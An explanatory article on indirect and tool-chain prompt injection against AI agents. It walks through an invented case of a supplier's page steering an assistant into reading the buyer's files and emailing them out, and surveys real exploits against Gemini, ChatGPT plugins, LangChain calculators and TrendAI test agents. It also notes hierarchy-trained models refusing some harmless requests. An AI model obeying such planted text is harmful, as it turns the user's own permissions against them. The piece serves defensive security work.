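# Prompt injection across an AI agent's tools: how retrieved text triggers code execution, and where guardrails miss it

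## How an agent reads text and calls tools

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools (a web search, a file reader, a mail sender, a program that runs code) and read what they return. People use agents to answer questions using the web, handle email, and write and run software. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text that the model treats as an instruction, and the agent carries it out. The text may be in a web page or email that the agent opened for its user. The attacker then needs no access to the agent, and the harm can come through a tool unrelated to the page or email. Following one task through an agent from start to finish shows how this can happen.

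### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text, often a word or part of a word) and produces more tokens. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so the software around it, called the harness, does that. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the programmer's machine.

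Suppose a programmer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at this step: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on file permissions, the current folder and, last, the programmer's request. It sends this to the model. The model produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call.

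A tool call is a name with arguments. In Bolin's example it amounts to this:

`shell(command="cat README.md", workdir="/Users/mbolin/code/codex5")`

The name specifies the shell, a tool that runs commands on the machine. The arguments give the command (print the contents of the README) and the folder to run it in. So far the model has only written a request, and nothing has run on the machine. The harness then runs the command, collects the output, appends the call and its result to the context, and sends the updated context back to the model. The model's next output may be another call, perhaps one that edits the file. The loop repeats until the model writes a message instead of a call. Bolin says a single turn could include hundreds of calls.

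The context mostly grows. Codex keeps the old context as an exact prefix of the new one so the server can reuse earlier computation, and it carries the history into the user's next request. Text that entered at the second step is therefore still in the context at the fortieth, unless the conversation has become so long that the harness has replaced the history with a condensed version.

In its basic form the loop also has no inspection step. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, write it out formally. The history *H* is a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The model picks a tool *t* and an argument *q*, the tool returns a string *o* = *t*(*q*), and the harness extends the history:

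*H*(next) = *H*(now) · (tool, *o*)

Whatever the string *o* contains, it goes in.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, specifies that the model writes the content of its own messages and can choose which tool to address. The application sets the role on every message, so the model cannot relabel a tool's result as something the user said. Because the harness carries out the actions the model proposes, a natural place for a check is just before the harness acts.

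### Tools that fetch and tools that act

Retrieval tools, such as search engines, file readers and mailbox readers, are meant to bring text into the context. Execution tools, such as calculators, shells, mail senders and code interpreters, are meant to compute or change something. A code interpreter runs program code that the model has written and returns the output. OpenAI asks its models to take extra care with calls whose effects are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

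*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line to decide which of an agent's actions need an audit. It excludes read-only operations and includes any call that could change another system, send information to someone, leave a lasting change, or deliver a result. It judges each call by what that call could do, not by the tool's name. The README example shows why. The model used a shell, which is an execution tool, to fetch some text, and its next call to the same tool could have deleted the file. Sorting tools by purpose is a reasonable start, and much of what follows concerns cases where it fails.

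Some of an agent's tools come with its harness, but many arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. Operators commonly protect agents with sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what executed code can reach, and guardrails, which are automatic checks outside the main model that can block or alter text or actions. Neither necessarily covers everything an agent can do. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

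### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C blames developers' habit of combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's reply as though a firm boundary had separated the two. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and the model approves one in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

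*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) sorts prompt injections by who supplies the text. In a direct prompt injection, the end user types it, for instance to make a company's translation service do something its owner never intended. In an indirect prompt injection, the text comes from a third party through a web page or a tool's result, and the user is usually the victim.

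The paper illustrates indirect injection with an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. The user asks for the latest email, which proposes a time to meet and then contains an instruction to forward every email in the inbox to the sender's address. The model issues the forwarding calls. The user only asked the assistant to read an email, but the payload (the action the attacker wanted, not the injected text) runs through a different function. This crossing from one tool to another is tool-chain injection.

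Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) set out indirect injection as a class of attack on applications built around language models in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a mock chat application on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, gave it tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and a simple memory, and fed it prepared content. In one demonstration, an incoming email made the model read the address book and forward the same text to the contacts, much as a computer worm spreads. In another, the injected text made the model store part of the attack in its memory. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and the stored text took effect again.

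They also tested real products. For Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, they put instructions in a web page's comments, hidden from human visitors. Prompts that the chat window normally filtered out got through when they came from the page. Results were weaker on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The injection worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

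Greshake and colleagues concluded that processing retrieved text in such an application is close to running someone else's code, since the text can determine whether and how the application calls its other tools. The models they tested are long out of date, but the structure they described is still in use. In 2026, Liu and colleagues confirmed 240 attacks on Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and 239 on Codex. They kept only the attacks that worked, so the counts establish that such attacks are feasible across many kinds of task but don't measure how often they succeed.

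### Why a model has no firm line between instruction and data

Security engineers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and a carelessly built site passes it to the database as part of the site's own command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command.

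A language model has no equivalent of that separation. Inside it, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Message roles reach the model as more text. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interfaces turn the structured list of messages into one sequence, in which special tokens show where each type of message begins. One of OpenAI's interfaces gives tool output its own item type, while Anthropic's carries tool results as marked blocks inside user messages. In both cases, the harness has to label text by its source, because a user's request and a stranger's paragraph would otherwise look alike. These labels are also input to the model. Unlike a database engine, which enforces its separation every time, the model has only a learned tendency to follow its labels, and some wordings will get past it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction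 Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the lack of an enforcement mechanism as the common diagnosis in the field.

Agents have good reason to follow some of the instructions they find, so even a perfect detector of imperative sentences could not tell which ones are attacks. A README contains instructions for building the project. A sports page may include an instruction to click for the score, which Wallace and colleagues say the model may follow if the user asked for the score. Whether a sentence is an attack therefore depends on how it relates to the user's aim, much more than on its grammar. Users also leave many details unstated. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* notes that the company expects the model to fill in details by itself in agentic work. An attacker can try to write text that passes for one of those details.

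### What ranking the sources changes

Model developers have responded by training models to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues rank the developer's system message first, the user's message second, the model's own earlier output third and tool results last. For cases where lower-ranked instructions fit the higher ones, they split a request into pieces, spread the pieces over the levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For cases where the instructions conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. For indirect injection, they had a second model write instructions into search results and rewarded it when it confused the model being trained.

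They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Robustness rose on all the main evaluations, by as much as 63%. It also rose for injections through tools other than browsing, which they had deliberately left out of the training data, so the improvement was not limited to web pages. However, the model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. For that version they also assumed that any instruction on a web page or in a tool result was illegitimate, which avoids the README problem entirely. They expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

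OpenAI has since written a more detailed ranking into the Model Spec: root rules, then system, developer and user instructions, then guidelines, with tool messages and quoted text at the bottom under "No Authority". A model should ignore instructions in such text unless a higher-ranked source delegates authority to it. This exception is necessary but awkward, because a user who tells an agent to follow the setup steps in a file gives that file some authority and may not know who last edited it. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

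Models have become harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested five recent models, without any added defence, on three sets of injection tests that used web and local content, and the models resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks. Average resistance fell to 62.10% on a test in which the attacker writes into the description of an MCP tool, and to 56.67% when the attacker writes into a "skill", a file of reusable guidance that an agent loads for instructions. This is roughly what one would expect if training has taught models to distrust text that looks like data but is less effective against text that could be a legitimate instruction.

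Ranking also depends on correct labels. He et al. found that if a harness copies text out of a tool result and presents it to a model as a user's message, the text gains the user's authority.

Training doesn't change the rest of the loop. The tool call in Bolin's example contains a tool name, arguments and an identifier that links it to its result, but no field for the text that prompted it. Unless someone adds a check, the harness runs a call prompted by a stranger's web page the same way it runs one the user wanted, with the same permissions.

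### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program in this position is called a confused deputy. The термin comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

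The compiler had legitimate permissions and, in effect, used them for someone who lacked them. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and its user's, with "no way to keep them apart". He considered having the compiler refuse the billing file by name but rejected the idea, because other files were also sensitive and the list would need constant upkeep. The engineers then added a way for the compiler to specify which authority it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output, and the compiler would have no other way to write that output.

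An agent holds its user's permissions over a mailbox, some files and perhaps a shell, and it reads text from anyone who can get a page or message to it. In Liu and colleagues' definition of indirect injection, planted content induces messages or tool calls that use permissions the agent already has. The attacker doesn't need to break a password or find a flaw in any of the tools.

David C accepts the comparison but argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, while a language model is "inherently confusable" and designers can only reduce the risk. In Hardy's compiler, each write had a definite purpose, either saving statistics or saving debugging output, and the compiler lacked only a way to indicate which. A language model has no reliable record of which passage led to a given tool call. David C therefore wants designers to put more effort into fixed, non-AI limits on what the system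 may do, and less into keeping bad text away from the model. To judge the stakes for a given product, he suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

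## How an instruction found by one tool triggers another

Tool-chain injection is an indirect prompt injection that arrives in the result of one tool call and carries out its payload through a later call. Both calls can use the same tool. For example, an agent might open a planted page in its browser, then send data out by opening a second address in the same browser. The attacker may add the later call or change a detail of one the user wanted.

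### A buyer compares three quotes

In an invented case, a buyer asks an assistant to compare three suppliers' quotes for forty office chairs and total the cost of each. The assistant has a search tool that returns web pages, a calculator, a code interpreter and email. The session also holds two files from earlier work, the buyer's budget and the contract with the current supplier. Supplier C has added an instruction to its price page to first "verify" the totals by running code over the session's files, then email the result to its quotes desk.

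| Step | Call the model writes | What the harness adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: supplier A's quote | A's price and delivery charge |
| 2 | Search: supplier B's quote | B's price and delivery charge |
| 3 | Search: supplier C's quote | C's price, then the planted paragraph |
| 4 | Code interpreter: a program that opens the session's files | The program's output, with the budget and contract terms |
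| 5 | Email: the output of step 4, to the address on C's page | A notice that the message has gone |
| 6 | Calculator: price times forty, plus delivery, for each supplier | Three totals |
| 7 | None; the model writes its answer | Nothing |

Nothing has gone wrong by the end of step 3. The context holds the system instructions, the buyer's request, and three tool calls with their results. The third result includes the planted paragraph. The model then has to produce the next step of the task. Supplier C has worded its paragraph to look like an implied sub-task, which is a step that the user didn't name but the task seems to need, such as converting a currency before adding two prices.

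Supplier C doesn't need to provide any code because the model writes the program at step 4. Anyone searching the supplier's page for code would find only English prose. The harness receives a well-formed call to a tool the buyer has enabled, and runs it. At step 5, the message's address comes from the supplier's page and its body from the buyer's own files. The totals in the buyer's comparison at step 6 are correct, so the buyer has no reason to look further unless the interface displays the calls.

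Current agents follow malicious instructions that blend into their work. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that works with its user's files, mail and chat accounts, on a real virtual machine with five recent models. In one of the two recurring failures, the agent followed planted instructions mixed into an otherwise legitimate task of several steps. The attacks included an ordinary-looking checklist with the attacker's goal as the last item.

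### Five conditions

For the attack on the buyer to work, five things have to hold:

1. The text reaches the agent. If the assistant never opens C's page, the paragraph stays where it is.
2. The model reads it. The harness might pass on only the price table and drop the rest of the page.
3. The model adopts it as a step. It might instead treat the paragraph as an odd remark on a price page and go straight to the calculator.
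4. A suitable tool is available, with permission. An assistant with only search and a calculator cannot open the files, and one that must ask before each email gives the buyer a chance to refuse.
5. The call has an effect the attacker wants. If the interpreter runs in a sandbox without the session's files, the program runs and finds nothing.

Removing any one of these conditions stops the attempt, though Supplier C can rewrite its page to suit the remaining tools. Only the third condition depends on the model's behaviour, while ordinary software can enforce limits on the fourth and fifth. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a presentation on attacking agents, Lynch (2025) of NVIDIA's AI Red Team tells developers to assume that attackers can control the model and to "be very careful about what tools your agent can access".

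The chance of success is a product of conditional chances:

*P*(success) = *P*(reaches) × *P*(read, if it reaches) × *P*(adopted, if read) × *P*(permitted call, if adopted) × *P*(wanted effect, if called)

Any factor on the right can therefore make the figure on the left low. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, twenty tasks that each needed three tools. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when he planted the instruction in the first tool's result, but in only 4 of 20 when he planted it in the second's. Most of the drop came from the first factor, because in 13 of the 20 second-tool runs the agent finished before making a second call and never encountered the instruction. It encountered the instruction in the other seven runs and followed it in four (57%), which gives 7/20 × 4/7 = 4/20.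 With the first tool, it followed the instruction in 12 of the 18 runs where it encountered it (67%). These counts are too small to show whether the agent was more cautious at the second tool.

LivePI's scoring uses a shorter version of the same idea. Zhao and colleagues multiply two yes-or-no values, one for whether the planted content affected the run and one for whether the attacker's goal was achieved. If the assistant tries to email the contract and the harness blocks the call, the values are 1 and 0. If it emails the contract to the wrong person by its own mistake, they are 0 and 1. The product is 0 in both cases, so neither run counts as a successful attack.

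### Added, altered, relayed and delayed calls

An **added call** is a call the task didn't require, such as the code run at step 4. One added call can be enough for the attacker. If Supplier C had wanted to do damage rather than steal, the "verification" program could have overwritten the budget file without sending an email.

**Altered arguments** leave the list of calls unchanged. Suppose the buyer had also asked the assistant to email the totals to a colleague, and Supplier C's page told readers to copy its quotes desk on all correspondence. The assistant sends the email the buyer asked for but adds the quotes desk as a recipient. Someone reviewing only the tool names would see nothing unusual.

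In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) treats these two patterns as separate classes, "tool hijack" and "parameter manipulation", and finds that they differ inside the models. His defence, which shifts the model's internal state while it processes tool results, largely neutralised added calls but resisted altered arguments in only 13 of 18 cases. With his probes, he could detect the decision to alter an argument only while the model was writing that argument, well after it had read the retrieved text. This is a good reason to test the patterns separately, since a defence that works against one may do much less against the other.

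In a **relay**, one tool's output becomes the next tool's input, as when the program's output becomes the body of the email at step 5. Each call can look harmless on its own, since opening a file and sending a message are both routine, but combining them lets an attacker steal data.

A **delayed call** is a tool call that injected text sets up in one turn of a conversation and the agent makes in a later one. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* documents one against Google's assistant. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog, found that Gemini generally did not call certain sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted content. He therefore used a document to plant a condition in Gemini's summary. If the user replied with some ordinary word, Gemini should save false facts about the user to its long-term memory.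 When the user did so, Gemini called the memory tool as if the user had asked for it. An earlier post on the blog, *Google Gemini*, described the same technique with an email.

Google's restriction applied only to the turn in which the document arrived. The summary was still in the context on the next turn, and no check connected the later call to the document. Rehberger recommended requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive call once untrusted text has entered a conversation. Google rated the risk as low in likelihood and impact. It later blocked delayed calls and the chaining of tools from planted text. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), the security firm then found a way around those measures, and Google confirmed a further fix in November 2025.

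### The ChatGPT plugins of 2023

Rehberger had shown in May 2023 that text retrieved by one tool could trigger another, soon after OpenAI let ChatGPT call outside services through add-ons called plugins. He first noticed that a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights with Expedia's plugin without any request from the user. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, he suggested calling this cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site under the visitor's identity. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reproduced the effect with a copy of one of the site's own articles, to which the reporter had added a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii. ChatGPT summarised the article and then searched for the flights.

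An unwanted flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a more powerful plugin and chose Zapier, which could read a user's email. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how a user asked ChatGPT to visit a page, which the WebPilot plugin fetched. ChatGPT followed the text planted there and used Zapier to retrieve the latest email, summarised it, and attached the summary to a web address belonging to the attacker. It then opened that address with WebPilot, which sent the summary to the attacker. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, published on his weblog, Simon Willison called it the first working proof of concept of its kind that he had seen.

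A tool meant for fetching pages had thus become a way to send data out. This differs from request forgery in browsers, where a forged request usually matters because it changes something. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that with plugins, reading is dangerous too, because ChatGPT had several ways to pass on what it read.

There was no check between one plugin's output and the next plugin's call. Zapier responded by requiring an authenticated confirmation from the user, which removed the fourth condition but not the first three. The authentication matters because an attacker could otherwise plant text instructing ChatGPT to click a confirmation link in the chat.

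### Return-to-tool

Researchers at the security company Trend Micro use a newer term, "return-to-tool", for a closely related class of attack. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park defines it as indirect prompt injection in which the planted instruction makes an agent call its authorised tools against whoever it serves. He compares it to return-oriented programming, an older technique in which an attacker strings together fragments of code that a program already contains. In return-to-tool, the approved tools take the place of those fragments. Park separates delivery (how the text reaches the model) from exploitation (what the tools then do). *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise treats delivery as separate from the injected text, so that a tester can vary one while holding the other fixed.

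TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* gives three case studies. In the first, a support agent read customers' tickets from a database through an MCP server advertised as read-only. A planted ticket led the agent to read a table of login tokens and post them as a comment on the ticket, where the attacker could collect them. The agent did this with two calls to the same database tool. The server should have refused the second call, which wrote the comment, but it accepted several statements in a single query, which let a write bypass read-only mode. Datadog, a monitoring company, had disclosed the flaw in August 2025, but a packaged copy of the server with more than 100,000 downloads stayed available on Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software, until TrendAI reported it in January 2026.

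In the second case, the agent's only job was to give each ticket a priority, but it could write anywhere in the database. A planted ticket made it encrypt every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker had chosen. The agent then set the ticket's priority and reported only that. No check tested whether the encryption was part of the agent's job. TrendAI reproduced the attack on six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which newer releases have since replaced.

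The third system processed passports for a bank's identity checks. Software turned an uploaded image into text, and an agent extracted the name, dates and other fields into a database. Hidden text in one passport made the agent copy other customers' details into the attacker's record, which the system displayed to the attacker for confirmation. The hidden text didn't name any tools, so the model inferred which ones to use. The second condition would have failed if the image conversion had dropped that text. The larger fault was that the agent could read every customer's record, although the person uploading a passport could see only their own.

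TrendAI built all three test systems itself. For the passport case, it tested 200 planted texts on each of 13 models (2,600 runs) and reported that most major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one text. This shows that the problem is widespread but doesn't give a success rate, and it falls well short of supporting Part I's subtitle, "Your AI Agent Is Already Compromised".

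One remedy in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* is a proxy that permits only listed database operations. It would break the fourth condition by stopping the second attack when the agent tried to switch on the encryption functions. Another remedy, restricting the passport agent to the current customer's rows, would break the fifth condition, because the same query would run but return nothing worth stealing.

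Park's definition of return-to-tool overlaps only partly with tool-chain injection. Return-to-tool covers planted text however it reaches the model, including in a document that the harness pastes straight into the prompt, whereas tool-chain injection requires the text to arrive in a tool's result. Return-to-tool also requires the agent to act against the party it serves, a condition that the Expedia flight search barely meets. Cross-plugin request forgery is narrower in another way, because its name implies two different plugins. The term fits the stolen email well but fits the login tokens badly, since a single database tool did everything in that case.

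### Attacks with a different route or outcome

If Supplier C had planted a line telling assistants to recommend its chairs, and the model had complied, the buyer would only have received bad advice. That would be indirect injection but not tool-chain injection, because the model would have made no further tool call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists three things a planted instruction can influence in an agent: which tool the model selects, what arguments it supplies, and how it interprets earlier results. The third affects only the answer unless another call follows. *Invitation Is All You Need*, a study of Google's Gemini assistants whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), similarly distinguishes poisoning a conversation's context from misusing tools.

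Planted words can also end up in a legitimate tool call incidentally. If the assistant quotes C's paragraph in an email the buyer asked for, Russinovich would record this as "contamination", which he reports separately and never counts as a compromise. A false price for the chairs on C's page would also make the calculator's total wrong, but it contains no instruction.

Malicious tool descriptions cause more confusion, partly because the security company CrowdStrike uses nearly the same name for them in *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026). In one of its examples, the description of a tool for calculating metrics contains an instruction to add a hidden recipient whenever the agent emails a report. The email tool is untouched, and the outcome is the same as with an altered argument. But the instruction arrives with the list of tools, before the agent has fetched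 anything, so a check on retrieved pages would miss it. CrowdStrike's remedies include signing the descriptions, fixing their versions and auditing them for hidden instructions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) classifies malicious descriptions as indirect injection through tool outputs, so two papers' figures for "indirect injection" may cover different attacks.

A dishonest employee could also ask the assistant to open the contract and email it to Supplier C. The assistant would then call the same tools with the same arguments as in steps 4 and 5. This would not be an injection, because the instruction came from the user, and the remedy is to limit what the employee may do. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need provenance, a record of which source each piece of text or argument came from.

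### A calculation that the task needs

Supplier B's page is honest. It lists prices before tax and tells buyers to add 20% for the full cost, which the assistant does with the calculator. As at step 4, an instruction in one tool's result has led to a call to another tool. Even the fifth condition is weakly met, since B wanted buyers to do the sum.

B is not an injection, though, because it doesn't conflict with the buyer's aim. The buyer asked for totals, a total without tax would be wrong, and the buyer would approve the call if shown its arguments and effects. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) built test prompts in which only the user's request determines whether the model should obey a command. In some, the user asks the model to carry out a request to calculate 24 plus 76, which makes that request an instruction. In others, the user asks for a summary of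 a note containing the same words, which are then data.

Yu and colleagues could read this difference from the internal state of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. A simple classifier scored 0.924, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after they reversed the link between a command's role and its quotation marks. They then transferred the role-related part of the state between paired prompts that called for different tools. The transfer never changed the model's choice of tool at the layers they tested from 8 to 16, but it changed between 82% and 98% of choices at those from 18 to 22. The experiment is weak evidence about large agents because it involved one small model choosing between two tool names. It suggests, however, that a model's internal state can encode that a command is only data before that information has much influence on what the model does next.

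A test for injection has to judge the whole tool call, including its arguments and what it can reach. Checking only for harm is the wrong test, because the Expedia search did almost no harm but nobody had asked for it. Checking whether the task needs the call is not quite enough either. If B's page had told the assistant to work out the tax by running a program over the session's files, the calculation would still be necessary, but the files would be irrelevant to it.

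The user's wording can make even this unclear. For example, the buyer might have typed "follow the steps on each supplier's page". Russinovich calls this delegated authority and excludes it from the scope of his defence, because obeying the page is then arguably correct. Such a general instruction hardly covers mailing a contract to a stranger, so step 5 would still be an attack. Step 4 is harder to classify because the buyer authorised the page's steps but probably never imagined that one of them would open the budget.

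## Why calculators and code interpreters can carry out an attack

The buyer's assistant used a calculator for its legitimate sums, but supplier C's page got it to open the buyer's files with a code interpreter. A calculator can carry the same risk, even though most people would call it harmless. Some calculators have turned out to be code interpreters underneath, so anyone who could influence the sum could run a program.

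### Two ways to build a calculator

A calculator tool receives a line of text from the model and returns a number. A developer can build one with a parser that accepts only arithmetic. Three rules are enough:

- An expression is a term, or an expression plus or minus a term.
- A term is a factor, or a term multiplied or divided by a factor.
- A factor is a number, or an expression in brackets.

The text `(40 * 120) + 150` fits these rules, so the parser splits it into numbers and operators and works out 4,950. A line of code that opens the budget file doesn't fit, because the rules have no place for letters, and the parser returns an error. Someone with complete control of the text can obtain a number of their choice or an error, and nothing else. (If the developer adds powers, an enormous one could tie up the machine, so the tool also needs a time limit.)

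Instead of writing a parser for arithmetic, a developer can pass the text to a programming language that already does it. Python has two built-in functions that can do this. `eval` works out any Python expression, and `exec` runs any Python program. Either one handles far more mathematics than a simple parser would. But Python can also open files, start other programs and connect to the internet, so a calculator built this way can too. This calculator and one with its own parser give the same answers to ordinary sums, and their descriptions in an agent's list of tools could be identical.

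### LLMMathChain

LangChain, an open-source library for building applications around language models, included a calculator called LLMMathChain that relied on `exec`. In LangChain, a "chain" is a fixed series of steps around a model. Users could ask this one math questions in ordinary language. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* gives the example of asking for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. The chain inserted the question into a prompt template, the model wrote Python code to answer it, a Python interpreter ran the code, and the chain returned the result.

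The design relied on the template to keep the model's code mathematical, whatever the user asked. NVIDIA's AI Red Team showed that whoever controlled the question could also control the code. The team told the model to reproduce a piece of code instead of giving it a problem to solve. The model did so, and the interpreter ran the code and printed the contents of a file. Nothing checked the code before it ran, and the interpreter could run the full Python language, so almost any other program would have worked too.

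This was a direct injection against an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. NVIDIA points out that the injected text can also come from outside sources. In an agent, the model that writes the "maths question" may have just read a stranger's web page, which gives the page's author the same opportunity as the user in NVIDIA's test.

Someone outside NVIDIA had already reported the flaw publicly on LangChain's GitHub page on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain had no immediate remedy, so at the end of March NVIDIA requested an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. The resulting entry, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and lists LangChain versions through 0.0.131 as affected. NVIDIA gives 0.0.141 as the version with the fix, so the versions in between were probably vulnerable too. An assessment added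 in February 2025 lists no known exploitation.

NVIDIA found the same pattern in two more LangChain chains. One called web services, and an attacker could redirect it to a different address. The other queried databases, and an attacker could make it run their own SQL. Both chains turned a model's reply into a call to an outside service with too little checking. NVIDIA advised developers to treat everything a model writes as though it came from anyone who had put text into the prompt, and to run each call with the lowest privilege that any of those contributors holds.

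Under that rule, once the assistant had read supplier C's page, its code would have had no access to the buyer's files, because supplier C has none. This would have stopped the theft, but it would also have stopped the assistant from checking the totals against the budget if the buyer had asked for that after the search.

### The repair and its own flaw

LangChain's contributors discussed putting the interpreter in a sandbox. According to issue 5294 on the project's GitHub page, they ran into problems with the environment and replaced `exec` with a call to NumExpr, a library for fast numerical calculation. The issue describes this as restricting the chain to mathematical functions.

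NumExpr is meant for evaluating numerical expressions, but it calls `eval` on its input, according to its *Release Notes*. The model's text therefore went from the LangChain chain to NumExpr and then to `eval`. In September 2023, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* recorded that attackers could run arbitrary code in LangChain 0.0.245 this way. LangChain fixed the vulnerability in version 0.0.308.

NumExpr's maintainers had noticed that many projects were using their library on text typed by users. In version 2.8.5 they added a filter that rejects double underscores, colons, semicolons and nearly all attribute access (the dot notation that reaches into a Python object). The filter also rejected some legitimate input, including certain numbers in scientific notation, so the maintainers loosened it in later versions. Since 2.8.6, developers have been able to switch it off.

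A filter of this sort is weaker than the arithmetic parser, which accepts only the forms its three rules describe. The filter lets through any form its author didn't think to block, and that text goes to a general-purpose language.

LangChain's later record shows how easy it is to leave gaps in such filters. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) concerns PALChain, which also runs Python written by a model. LangChain had fixed an earlier flaw in it, but the fix didn't prohibit imports, Python statements that load more code, so attackers could use one to get around it. LangChain introduced another chain, for symbolic mathematics, on 5 October 2023, about five weeks after the NumExpr flaw became public. That chain passed text to a function in the SymPy library which, as OSV's *CVE-2024-46946* notes, uses `eval`, and this flaw also scored 9.8.

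PALChain and the symbolic chain were in langchain_experimental, the separate package to which LangChain (2023) had moved every component with a catalogued flaw that July. Developers could tell from the move which components to be wary of, but the components were no safer to run.

Some libraries try to offer a restricted form of Python. The documentation for one of them, asteval, says that it avoids every exploit of `eval` its developers know about, but that making any program that takes user input perfectly safe is difficult. A small grammar is enough to total forty chairs. But if people want the calculator to fit a curve or solve an equation as well, each added function gives the developer more to check.

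LangChain has since deprecated LLMMathChain. Its reference page, *LLMMathChain*, recommends a calculator tool that the model calls directly. The sample code for that tool still uses NumExpr. It passes an empty table of global names and supplies only pi and *e*, but its safety still depends in part on NumExpr's filter.

### One permission for every program

A code interpreter is meant to run `exec` on a model's text, but doing so in a calculator is a serious vulnerability. Yurtsev and Friis, two LangChain developers, made this point in a change titled *Remove Python REPL from community*. (A REPL is an interpreter that runs code as it receives it.) They removed the tool from one LangChain package to satisfy security policies that check for `exec`, but insisted that it was not a security risk and was "behaving as expected". They are right that the interpreter has no bug to patch. Any danger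 comes from what its programs can reach and who can influence them.

A list of permitted tools says little about either. Recall that a tool *t* with argument *q* returns *t*(*q*). Permission covers *t*, while an attacker who has taken control of the model chooses *q*. The permission therefore amounts to:

effects(*t*) = the union of effects(*t*(*q*)) over every argument *q* that the tool accepts

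For the arithmetic parser, the union contains numbers and errors. For a mail sender, it contains every possible message to every address, but only messages. For a code interpreter, *q* is a program, so the union contains everything the interpreter's process has the permissions and connections to do. If the buyer had switched off the assistant's email tool but left the interpreter with network access, Supplier C's program could still have sent the budget itself.

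Even for simpler tools, the name and description can leave out an effect. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that is described as writing a file but also logs the file's size to a metrics service. They propose analysing a tool's code for every effect it could have. This works for most tools because they contain a fixed program. But a code interpreter receives its program only when the agent calls it, so the same analysis would have to report every effect that the language and its environment allow.

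Adam and colleagues also describe harm from tools that each worked correctly. A user asks an agent to start a project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, which the agent publishes too. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with no attacker involved. A fixed rule against network access would prevent the leak but also block all publishing, and they expect users to disable such a rule quickly.

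Adam and colleagues note that users tire of being asked to approve each call, and that approval assumes they understand what a shell command will do. With a code interpreter, they would have to read a new program each time.

### What a sandbox leaves within reach

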